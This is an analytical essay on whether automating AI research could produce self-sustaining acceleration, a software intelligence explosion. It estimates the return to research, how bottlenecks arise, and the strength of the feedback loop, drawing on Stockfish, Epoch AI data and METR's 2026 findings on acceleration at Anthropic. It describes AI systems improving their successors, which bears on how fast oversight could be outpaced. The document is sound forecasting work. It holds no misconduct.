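How quickly growth accelerates depends on how fast machines improve. If they continue to improve as they have in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people become more productive.

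Those dates are quite uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how far industries had automated each of their tasks in different years. They find that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, this lower bound would drop to 0.1 points. The model also uses a β of 3 for the whole economy, so its timescale doesn't apply to software, which improves much faster.

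### Using up the improvements within reach

Bottlenecks can also arise within a single research problem. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, though slowly. AI agents pick faster and more cheaply but can reach only the share h that hangs low enough. With human effort x and agent effort y, measured in suitable units, the share of apples left is

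h e^(−x−y) + (1−h) e^(−x)

Suppose agents can reach the lowest 40 percent of the apples, and people have already picked half the apples at every height. Of the original apples, 20 percent are left within the agents' reach and 30 percent are left above it. Agents can quickly pick the 20 percent, but running them again, or running a thousand copies, won't get any more apples. People continue to pick a constant fraction of whatever is left for each unit of effort.

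To connect this to Jones's equation, Cunningham and Shetty assume that A^β is proportional to ln(1/s), where s is the share of apples left. Human effort alone then gives a constant elasticity, as in the standard model. Unlimited agent effort raises A^β by as much as ln(1/(1−h)) units of human effort would, which is 0.51 units if h is 0.4. In the example people have put in 0.69 units, so the agents add the equivalent of about three quarters of all human work so far. If people had put in ten times as much, the agents would still add 0.51 units, but this would be only 7 percent of the human total.

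Each new generation of agents produces a jump, after which the company goes back to relying on people. Progress may still look smooth, because companies release new models often and human discoveries can open up new opportunities for agents. The basic model leaves out these opportunities and the ways AI makes human researchers faster.

Some evidence supports this pattern. In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. It found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11 percent. Karpathy hadn't found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements from AI systems saved about 1 percent each, while Muon, a training method that people invented, saved 21 percent. These examples show the reach of agents in early 2026, which should grow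 under the model.

Agents can also improve their successors. If the improvements they find let the next generation find harder ones, progress can sustain itself without people, provided there are enough improvements just beyond what current agents can find. Each doubling of the agents' time horizon has to lead to improvements that more than double the horizon of the next generation. This requirement resembles Tadepalli's capability condition. Cunningham and Shetty have no efficiency condition because they assume that AI labour is already plentiful.

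### How far the elasticity can fall

Let s be the elasticity of effort to AI labour, and suppose that efficiency affects research only by increasing AI labour. A 1 percent rise in A then raises effort by s percent and the growth rate by λs − β percent. Growth accelerates as long as s is above β/λ, or 1/r.

If companies minimise their costs, s equals the share of research spending that goes to labour. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so labour's share was about 0.41, although not all of those salaries went to researchers. If AI took over all the labour with the same elasticity, growth would accelerate at first only if r were above 2.4.

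How s changes as AI labour grows depends on σ. With r at 3, acceleration stops when s falls to one third. If σ is 0.5, this happens after AI labour has grown by only 40 percent, but if σ is 0.9, it takes a 20-fold increase. If σ is 2, s rises, reaching 0.8 after a 33-fold increase in AI labour, so growth would accelerate even with r at 1.25.

With σ below 1, s doesn't have to fall if whatever AI labour can't replace becomes less of a constraint. For human tasks, this means automating more of them. In Tadepalli's model, with σ at 0.61, the ceiling set by human tasks doubles along with AI labour if AI takes over about 24 percent of the remaining human tasks each time. For experiments, it means getting the same information from less compute. If σ is 0, the number of experiments that fit on the same chips has to double each time AI labour does, or the extra researchers won't have the compute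 to test their ideas.

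## Measuring the return to research in AI

All of these models need a value for r, the return to research. The simplest estimate is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, which equals r on a balanced growth path:

r = g_A / g_R

When growth is as fast as it is in AI, both rates have to be continuous. A quantity that triples in a year grows at a continuous rate of ln 3, or about 1.1, and one that doubles grows at ln 2, or about 0.69. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is about 1.6.

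The method needs only two numbers and no guess at λ or β. The difficulty is measuring effort, because researchers, experiments and AI agents have no common unit.

### Adding up research effort

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of effort from the growth of its inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Here L stands for human researchers only, E is still experimental compute, and K is still the compute that runs AI researchers. The three shares add up to 1.

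The weights should be the elasticities of effort to each input. Nobody observes these directly, but they equal the spending shares if the company gets its research at the lowest possible cost. If the last dollar spent on salaries bought more research than the last dollar spent on chips, the company could get more research for the same money by hiring more people and renting fewer chips. It would shift money until the last dollar spent on either bought the same amount of research.

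From then on, the effect of a small increase in any input depends only on what the increase costs. Salaries made up about 41 percent of OpenAI's spending in the 2024 figures, so 1 percent more staff would have cost about 0.41 percent of total spending. If 1 percent more of every input raises effort by 1 percent, then 1 percent more staff raises it by about 0.41 percent.

In symbols, a company that minimises costs pays each input a price p_i proportional to its marginal product, ∂R/∂X_i, so

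S_i = p_i X_i / Σ p_j X_j = (∂R/∂X_i)(X_i/R)

The expression on the right is the elasticity. The second step assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles R. This assumption is harmless because R is only an index. If doubling every input less than doubles the rate of improvement, λ accounts for it.

Companies can misjudge what their inputs are worth, and the shares then reflect those mistaken beliefs. A bigger problem is that a shortage of good candidates keeps the salary share below the true elasticity, so the formula gives researchers too little weight.

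The growth of effort also equals the growth of total research spending minus the spending-weighted average growth of input prices. For example, if spending rises 2.5-fold in a year while wages rise 10 percent and compute prices fall 30 percent, effort almost triples under OpenAI's 2024 spending shares. This calculation doesn't require headcount data, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made price index for AI research.

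### Threefold growth on both sides

For their 2026 calculation, Cunningham and colleagues take the growth of efficiency from Epoch AI's study of language models, which found that the compute needed for a given performance falls to about a third each year. Total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. They round both inputs to threefold growth, which gives

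r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

When all inputs grow at about the same rate, the weights hardly matter. Even if staff only doubled each year, OpenAI's 2024 spending shares would give an r of 1.1. They have no data on the compute that runs AI researchers, so they assume its share of spending is still small.

The two growth rates come from different periods. The efficiency estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the figures for staff and chips are mostly more recent. On a balanced path this wouldn't matter, because both rates would be constant. But if effort had only doubled each year in the earlier period, the same efficiency growth would imply an r of 1.6.

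An r of 1 is also the threshold between fading progress and an explosion in the simplest feedback model, so a small error in either growth rate would change the prediction from one to the other.

### Chess programs and other software

The most careful estimates are older and come from other kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers regularly measure its playing strength. They converted gains in strength into equivalent gains in speed, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured effort by the number of tests, each a batch of games, that the project completed per day to check proposed changes.

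Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, so the growth ratio is 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the whole series, allowing for random noise and sudden jumps, they estimated a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15).

The ratio is so much higher because Stockfish was not on a balanced path. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A itself changes at the rate

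h = λ g_R − β g_A

which is zero on a balanced path. Solving for r gives

r = g_A/g_R + h/(β g_R)

With the fitted values, h is about −0.17, so a growth rate of 55 percent would be falling by roughly 16 percent a year. The correction of −1.6 lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 0.8. In general, the growth ratio overstates r when progress is slowing and understates it when progress is speeding up.

The evidence that effort had any effect is statistically significant for chess (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues call it weaker than they would like. Developers may also test more when the program seems to be improving quickly, which would confuse cause and effect. And the number of tests is a closer measure of experiments than of programmers, so the estimate reflects the return to labour only indirectly.

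The estimates for four other fields each use a single average rate of progress and measure effort by the number of people publishing papers. The estimation was Bayesian, starting from a very wide range of possible values and narrowing it with the data. The table gives 90 percent intervals, except for chess, where it gives the standard error.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Growth ratio | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
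|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | – | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true, have the highest r even though computer vision improved much faster. The figures imply that the number of authors working on SAT solvers grew only about 8 percent a year, while the number working on computer vision nearly doubled each year. The efficiency figure for SAT solvers is crude. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for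 hardware.

One data point isn't enough to test whether the equation fits, and the intervals assume that it does. The intervals also depend on the starting assumptions, especially the expected rate of progress in each field. The original range for r was 0.03 to 37.5. A single growth rate narrowed it a lot, but four of the five fields, including chess, are still consistent with values above and below 1.

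The same kind of analysis gives an r of about 0.25 for the whole US economy, assuming that research has some positive effect. Bloom and colleagues earlier found 0.32. Software research therefore seems to have a much higher return than research in general, although the economic data alone are too weak to show that more researchers raised productivity.

It is a matter of judgment which field is the best guide to AI. Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because it has the best data, and regards those data as weak evidence against an explosion. Forethought prefers computer vision because that field is closer to the systems that might automate research. Neither field exactly matches the efficiency of running AI researchers. The computer vision data concern training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn a task.

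### Gains that efficiency figures miss

Forethought's 2025 analysis starts from these estimates, discusses what they omit, and adds a very rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median improvement in these algorithms was 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, so r would be about 4. Forethought advises treating this estimate especially cautiously.

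It then makes two upward adjustments, the first for improvements that multiply the gains from better training. Developers can fine-tune a trained model, give it tools or make it run faster. While the cost of training a model falls to a third, its productivity in use may also double. If the same research effort produces both gains, r is higher, perhaps by up to a factor of two.

The second adjustment is for new capabilities. Learning to follow instructions made language models far more useful, but a measure based on matching an older model's performance captures little of that. Forethought counts such an improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's research output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This adjustment could plausibly raise r by another factor of two.

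Applying both adjustments in full to the computer vision estimate would give an r of almost 6. Forethought gives a more cautious range of about 1 to 4, which is a judgment without a confidence level.

These adjustments seem right in principle, but they have to apply to both the gains and the research effort. People who build tools for language models or collect feedback for training them don't appear in a count of computer vision authors. If their number grew faster than the number of vision researchers, including their gains but not their effort would overstate r.

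Forethought also makes a downward adjustment, because past progress came with growing compute, which an explosion on existing chips would lack. This lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. The upward and downward adjustments roughly cancel out, so 1 is again near the middle of the final range.

More recently, Garicano and Imas (2026) estimated an economic model of self-improving AI. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

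This is evidence that β in Jones's equation is above 0, which counts against Romer's assumption, but r could still be above 1.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ even more than estimates of effort. The threefold annual gain that Cunningham and colleagues use is for pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. They also cite two estimates for everything developers do to improve a model. Work by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gives 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives tenfold. Forethought's doubling every six months is fourfold a year.

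| Annual gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles every year | r if effort triples | r if effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

If effort triples every year, r is between 1 and 2.1, depending on the estimate. The statistical uncertainty within a single estimate is also large. Epoch AI's 95 percent interval for language models, a halving of required compute every 5 to 14 months, implies an r from 0.5 to 1.5.

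The estimates differ partly because they cover different amounts of the work. Fine-tuning, better data and tools can make a model much more useful without reducing the compute needed for pretraining. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in particular areas as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times. Gains of that size in one area may do little elsewhere, so an average over many tests will be lower.

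The wider estimates already include some of the gains that Forethought adds separately. Someone who starts from the tenfold figure and then doubles r to allow for fine-tuning and tools would count those gains twice.

The estimate also depends on which kind of efficiency is measured. According to an informal analysis that Forethought cites, the cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, or fallen about tenfold per year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Forethought's six-month figure is a compromise between the 3.6 months for running models and the eight months for training them.

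Results also vary widely by task. In early work by OpenAI, training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every 4 to 6 months for translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The translation and Dota estimates were rougher and covered shorter periods.

Most estimates for recent models are also indirect. Researchers estimate how much extra compute should have raised capability, and attribute the rest of the increase to better algorithms. The result depends on the assumed relationship between compute and capability, and on how much compute companies used, which has become much harder to find out since 2024. It also depends on the size of the models, because some algorithmic gains are larger at larger scales.

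An estimate of r should compare improvements with the effort that produced them. The tenfold estimate covers the whole range of improvements, so total staff and research compute are a reasonable measure of effort for it. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, so the matching measure is the people and chips that work on pretraining. If their number has grown more slowly than the total, the threefold figure implies an r above 1.

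### Who counts as a researcher

The staff figures for AI companies include people who do no research. If a company that once employed mainly researchers hires a large sales team, its headcount grows faster than its research effort and the calculated r is too low. A thousand new employees also probably add less than the first thousand did, if the company hired the strongest candidates first.

It is also unclear whose research to count. A company's algorithms improve partly because of ideas from universities and competitors. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new, because they start from a smaller base. With efficiency tripling every year, r is 1 if effort also triples, as it roughly has at the leading companies. If we instead counted all AI researchers worldwide, and their number grew by 30 percent a year (an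 invented figure), r would be 4.2.

The right answer presumably lies between these extremes, since a company uses outside ideas but has to adapt them. In principle the data could show which measure predicts progress best, but in most fields they are too noisy.

### Credit for the chips

Compute grew along with the number of human researchers, so measuring research input by headcount alone attributes all the gains from more compute to the researchers.

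If a company's efficiency triples every year while its staff doubles and its research compute grows 3.3-fold, dividing efficiency growth by staff growth, both measured in doublings, gives an r of 1.6. Dividing instead by the average growth of staff and compute, weighted by OpenAI's 2024 spending shares, gives an r of 1.1, the return to doubling both together. Doubling staff alone would raise research effort by about 0.41 doublings and eventually raise efficiency by about 0.46 doublings. The calculation based on headcount therefore overstates the productivity of extra labour by a factor of about 3.5.

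This matters for a software explosion, which would bring far more labour but no more chips. Better software may reduce the compute that experiments need, but Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. Forethought adds that each increase in compute may have made new, easy improvements available that only worked at the larger scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not get these new improvements.

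People and compute grew at the same time, so the historical record can't easily separate their contributions. Erdil and colleagues describe a similar problem in US productivity data. The level of technology and the number of researchers are so closely correlated there (0.974) that 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Annual data from a few AI companies would be no more informative unless some of the companies had added people and compute at very different rates.

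Even the chip figures don't quite match what the formula requires, because the 3.3-fold growth is for all AI chips in the world, including those that serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, but there is no comparable time series.

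### An average over the past

A ratio of growth rates measured over ten years gives the average r for that period. If improvements have recently become harder to find, the current r is below that average, and r could change again by the time AI does all the research.

Forethought argues that r has to fall eventually. There must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and at that limit more research would achieve nothing, so r would be zero. There is no strong reason to think that AI systems just good enough to replace human researchers would already be close to that limit. Humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, and such systems would probably need far more computation to learn than a person does. A sudden fall in r therefore seems unlikely, but this doesn't tell us how far r will fall before research is fully automated, though earlier automation would leave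 less time for it to fall.

### Growth out of balance

The growth ratio also assumes that progress is steady and that effort grows at a constant rate. By 2026 neither seems to be true.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. This compute runs AI agents that write code for OpenAI's own staff. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. Cunningham and colleagues take the report as a sign that effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year. They still use threefold growth in their calculation because the share is probably still low and their estimate of efficiency growth is from 2024.

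The spending-share formula is hard to use when shares change this quickly. Suppose compute is the only research input, total compute and efficiency both triple every year, and the share going to coding agents rises from 0.1 to 10 percent in six months (the shares are invented). The compute running agents then grows 173-fold, and the result depends on when one measures the weights.

| Weights used | Growth of effort in six months | r |
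|---|---|---|
| Shares at the start | 1.6-fold | 1.2 |
| Shares at the end | 2.5-fold | 0.6 |
| Shares updated continuously | 1.7-fold | 1.0 |

Continuous updating is the correct method, and it gives exactly the growth of total compute. Each chip the company moves to coding agents leaves one fewer for experiments, and if the company minimises costs, the last chip is worth the same in either use. So the hundredfold rise does not in itself mean that effort grew any faster.

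It does suggest that something else changed. OpenAI presumably moved the chips because its agents had become more useful, and a count of chips doesn't include that improvement. If better agents made effort grow faster than the number of people and chips, dividing by the measured growth gives an estimate of r that is too high.

Faster progress would bias the ratio the other way. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee, quotes a METR study of Anthropic from autumn 2026. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Noahpinion, METR guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

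Critics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully resolve this, because compute for experiments and for AI agents also counts as research effort. Anthropic redacted much of the data in the public version, so outsiders can't divide one growth rate by the other. The study also measured capability, which can rise without any gain in efficiency.

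If efficiency growth has sped up as well, the correction from the chess example applies with the opposite sign. When efficiency and effort both triple every year, the ratio of their growth rates is 1. But if the growth rate of efficiency is also doubling every two years, r is 1.6 when β is 0.5 and 2.6 when β is 0.2. The growth ratio therefore gives r without an estimate of β only when growth is balanced.

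### Experiments and better data

More years of the same data would help little with these problems if people, chips and efficiency all keep growing together. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue for experiments instead. Experts disagree about whether harder discoveries or a lack of compute would stop the feedback, and both questions depend on what happens when one input changes and the others don't.

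The most direct experiment would give research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute. Random assignment removes the correlation between the two inputs and prevents a company from giving more of both to projects that look promising.

For example, doubling a team's researchers might speed up its progress by 30 percent and doubling its compute by 40 percent, which would give elasticities of about 0.38 and 0.49. If labour and compute combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, doubling both should speed up progress by 82 percent (1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82). A larger effect would mean that σ is below 1, and a smaller one that it is above 1. Measuring these effects would give much better evidence on σ than the spending data that Whitfill and Wu used, which fit values both below and above 1.

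Such an experiment would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI agents, which would cost less and test more directly what AI labour can do. They also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would be guessing, but about projects they know well. Nobody seems to have collected such answers systematically.

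Varying labour and compute would reveal λ but not β, and r depends on both. To estimate β, researchers would have to compare progress at different levels of technology, perhaps by giving one team training code from 2020 and a similar team code from 2026, then measuring how quickly each improves it. The teams would have to avoid using later improvements they already know about, which would be difficult for people and for AI models trained on recent papers. Results from a single team could also understate duplication, since ten teams that all double in size may pursue the same ideas.

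Companies could improve the historical estimates more cheaply by publishing figures they presumably already have. The most useful figures would be the training compute of models released since 2024, the number of researchers counted separately from other staff, and spending on experiments and on AI agents over time. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting, as of October 2026, of how much research AI companies have automated or how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments. Without figures for spending on agents, even estimates of how much research effort has grown since the start of 2026 are largely guesses.

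## From efficiency to capability

The return to research relates effort to efficiency, but greater efficiency only reduces the compute needed to train the same model. To get a better model, a company has to put the saved compute back into training, and how much the model improves depends on how capability responds to compute.

The equation R = KA omits this step because better software enters it only as an increase in the number of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues replace the single link from efficiency to research effort with two links, in which efficiency raises capability and capability raises research effort.

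### Three elasticities in a loop

In the model, capability C depends on effective compute, which is efficiency A times training compute T. Doubling A therefore improves capability as much as doubling T. Let e_C be the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and e_R the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, with the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

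If A rises by 1 percent, capability rises by e_C percent and research effort by e_R e_C percent. By Jones's equation, this raises dA/dt by λ e_R e_C percent. The higher level of A also changes dA/dt directly, by 1−β percent. The percentage growth rate of A rises only if the two effects add up to more than 1 percent:

1 − β + λ e_R e_C > 1

Subtracting 1−β from both sides and dividing by β, which has to be above 0, gives

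r e_R e_C > 1

The strength of the loop, F, is the return to research (r) times the response of effort to capability (e_R) times the response of capability to efficiency (e_C). With R = KA, effort rises one for one with efficiency, so e_R e_C = 1 and the condition is again r > 1.

The derivation assumes that a 1 percent rise in effort has the same effect whether people or AI systems supply it. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore take an r measured mostly from human research and apply it to AI.

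It also leaves out the extra copies that R = KA described. In an appendix, they treat the efficiency of running models as a separate technology with its own loop, which could make the system accelerate when F alone would not. They think this loop is currently weak. When METR let agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, so more copies would have added little.

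### Fifteen percent per index point

The calibration sets r to 1 because efficiency and effort both grow threefold. Capability, C, is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one more index point multiplies C by about 2.7. A regression of the index on the logarithm of training compute has a slope of about 6.5, so doubling compute adds 4.5 points. Since A and T have the same effect in the model, e_C is also 6.5.

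The condition then becomes

e_R > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Because the index is the logarithm of C, e_R is the continuously compounded percentage rise in research effort per index point. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would therefore have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, which gives

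e_R ≈ ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

This makes F about 0.56. To reach 1, research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points.

The comparison is loose because the engineers were rating Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But this hardly matters, since a fourfold gain would meet the threshold only if the gap between the models shrank from 16 points to 9.

The value of r matters much more. If r were 2, which is within the range of the estimates, the threshold would be about 8 percent per point and the reported gain would exceed it. The e_C estimate of 6.5 could also be too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression that doesn't separate them would attribute some of the effect of better algorithms to compute. A lower e_C would raise the threshold.

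### Why fourfold is probably too high

The figure is the median answer of 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the real number is somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Experiments show much smaller gains, though with older models. METR (2026) found that AI made experienced developers 19 percent slower in early 2025. In a later study, AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for developers from the first study and by 4 percent for new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, since some developers and tasks that would have benefited most dropped out of the experiment. It also warns that developers' own estimates can be unreliable.

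People may also report how much faster they work, when what matters is how much more value they produce. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. The two can differ because someone who can now build five dashboards in the time one used to take may need only two.

The volume of code has a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code would make them about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the estimate is 2.3 to 2.7 times. More verbose code would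 lower the estimate further, while help with tasks other than coding would raise it.

Even a correct figure for researchers would overstate the rise in research effort, because effort also includes experiments. If labour's share is 0.41, as in OpenAI's 2024 spending, making every researcher four times as productive raises effort only 1.8-fold (4^0.41).

| Gain over 16 index points | Rise in effort per point | F, with r at 1 |
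|---|---|---|
| 12-fold in effort (the threshold) | 15% | 1 |
| 4-fold in effort | 9% | 0.56 |
| 2.8-fold in effort | 6.5% | 0.42 |
| 4-fold in labour only | 3.6% | 0.23 |
| 2-fold in labour only | 1.8% | 0.12 |

I think the last two rows are closer to what the survey evidence supports, although the labour share is itself uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate e_R without asking people about productivity. If the amount of AI labour is K × C^q, where q measures the value of a better model relative to more copies, then e_R is q times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. They infer a q of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies, so one index point is worth as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies. If AI researchers took 10 percent of spending (an invented figure, since companies don't publish the real one), F would be between 0.1 and 0.2. With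 q at 0.3, the share would have to exceed half before the loop could sustain itself.

### The average and the present value

The calculation above gives an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the current value of e_R. If models became useful for research only recently, the average understates the current value. Suppose AI raised research effort by only 10 percent over the first 8 index points and brought it to four times its original level over the next 8. The average is still 9 percent per point, but the rate is 1 percent per point in the first half and 16 percent in the second, which is above the threshold.

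Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but was getting stronger and could reach that threshold soon. In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say its most uncertain part is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress.

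Newer self-reports would support a rapid rise if they were reliable. In October 2026, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. A doubling of effort would exceed the threshold if the two models were less than 4.5 index points apart. But the answers came from informal Slack polls, METR considered them very weak evidence, and they again describe labour rather than the whole research effort.

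METR's survey of technical workers suggests the opposite. Respondents put the gain in the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The multiple would therefore rise by 25 percent in the second year, after rising by 54 percent in the first. Most respondents do not work at frontier laboratories, so their experience may be a poor guide to AI research.

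### Faster progress at Anthropic

Another way to look for the effect of the loop is to measure the speed of progress. METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. thezvi quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They consider the overall doubling less certain than this interval suggests, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

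METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that these newer models are why the estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model.

A doubling is less than self-sustaining acceleration, and the three-term model shows how the two are related. Suppose people and chips for research grow at the rate g_X and training compute at the rate g_T. Effective compute, A × T, grows at the rate G = g_A + g_T. On a balanced path,

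g_A = r g_X + F G

Adding g_T to both sides and solving for G gives

G = (r g_X + g_T) / (1 − F)

A loop of strength F multiplies the growth of the index by 1/(1−F) relative to no loop. If F is 0.5, progress eventually becomes twice as fast and stays at that rate. If AI caused the entire acceleration and progress has settled at its new rate, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an F of 0.23 to 0.67, which is below the threshold.

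Both conditions are doubtful. If F were already above 1, the speed of progress would pass through twice the old rate as it rose, and the data at that moment would look much the same. A sudden jump in AI's usefulness could also double the speed for a while even with a weak loop, just as a jump in human effort does.

METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration would put F at around 0.4, but this is the least certain part of the assessment. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, quotes Anthropic's explanation for the large jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and confidently attributed the jump to human research. An acceleration can also come from a new kind of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence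 of acceleration in three of four capability metrics by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Readers can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

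METR says its estimate could be off in either direction. The true acceleration could be smaller, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation of research could make it larger. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

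In another November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A constant doubling time, even a short one, means steady exponential growth, so this trend doesn't show that the loop has reached its threshold.

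### A loop five to ten times too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to an F of 0.1 to 0.2. That is close to what the calibration gives if the survey gains count only as labour gains, and well below the 0.56 it gives if the fourfold figure is taken at face value.

Naam's main evidence is the gap between benchmarks and real research. OpenAI published how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80 percent of tasks that would take about 15 minutes. Naam estimates from capability scores that GPT-5.6 Sol should reach the same 80 percent on METR's benchmark with tasks that take a person 4 hours, about 16 times as long. He admits that the two sets of tasks differ,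 but doesn't think the difference can explain such a large gap.

This is a good reason to doubt that each index point adds much to autonomous research. It is a weaker argument about e_R as a whole, because AI can also raise research effort by helping people. METR's interviewees said most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from this, and Naam himself cites a chart in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research tasks at Anthropic but completes none autonomously.

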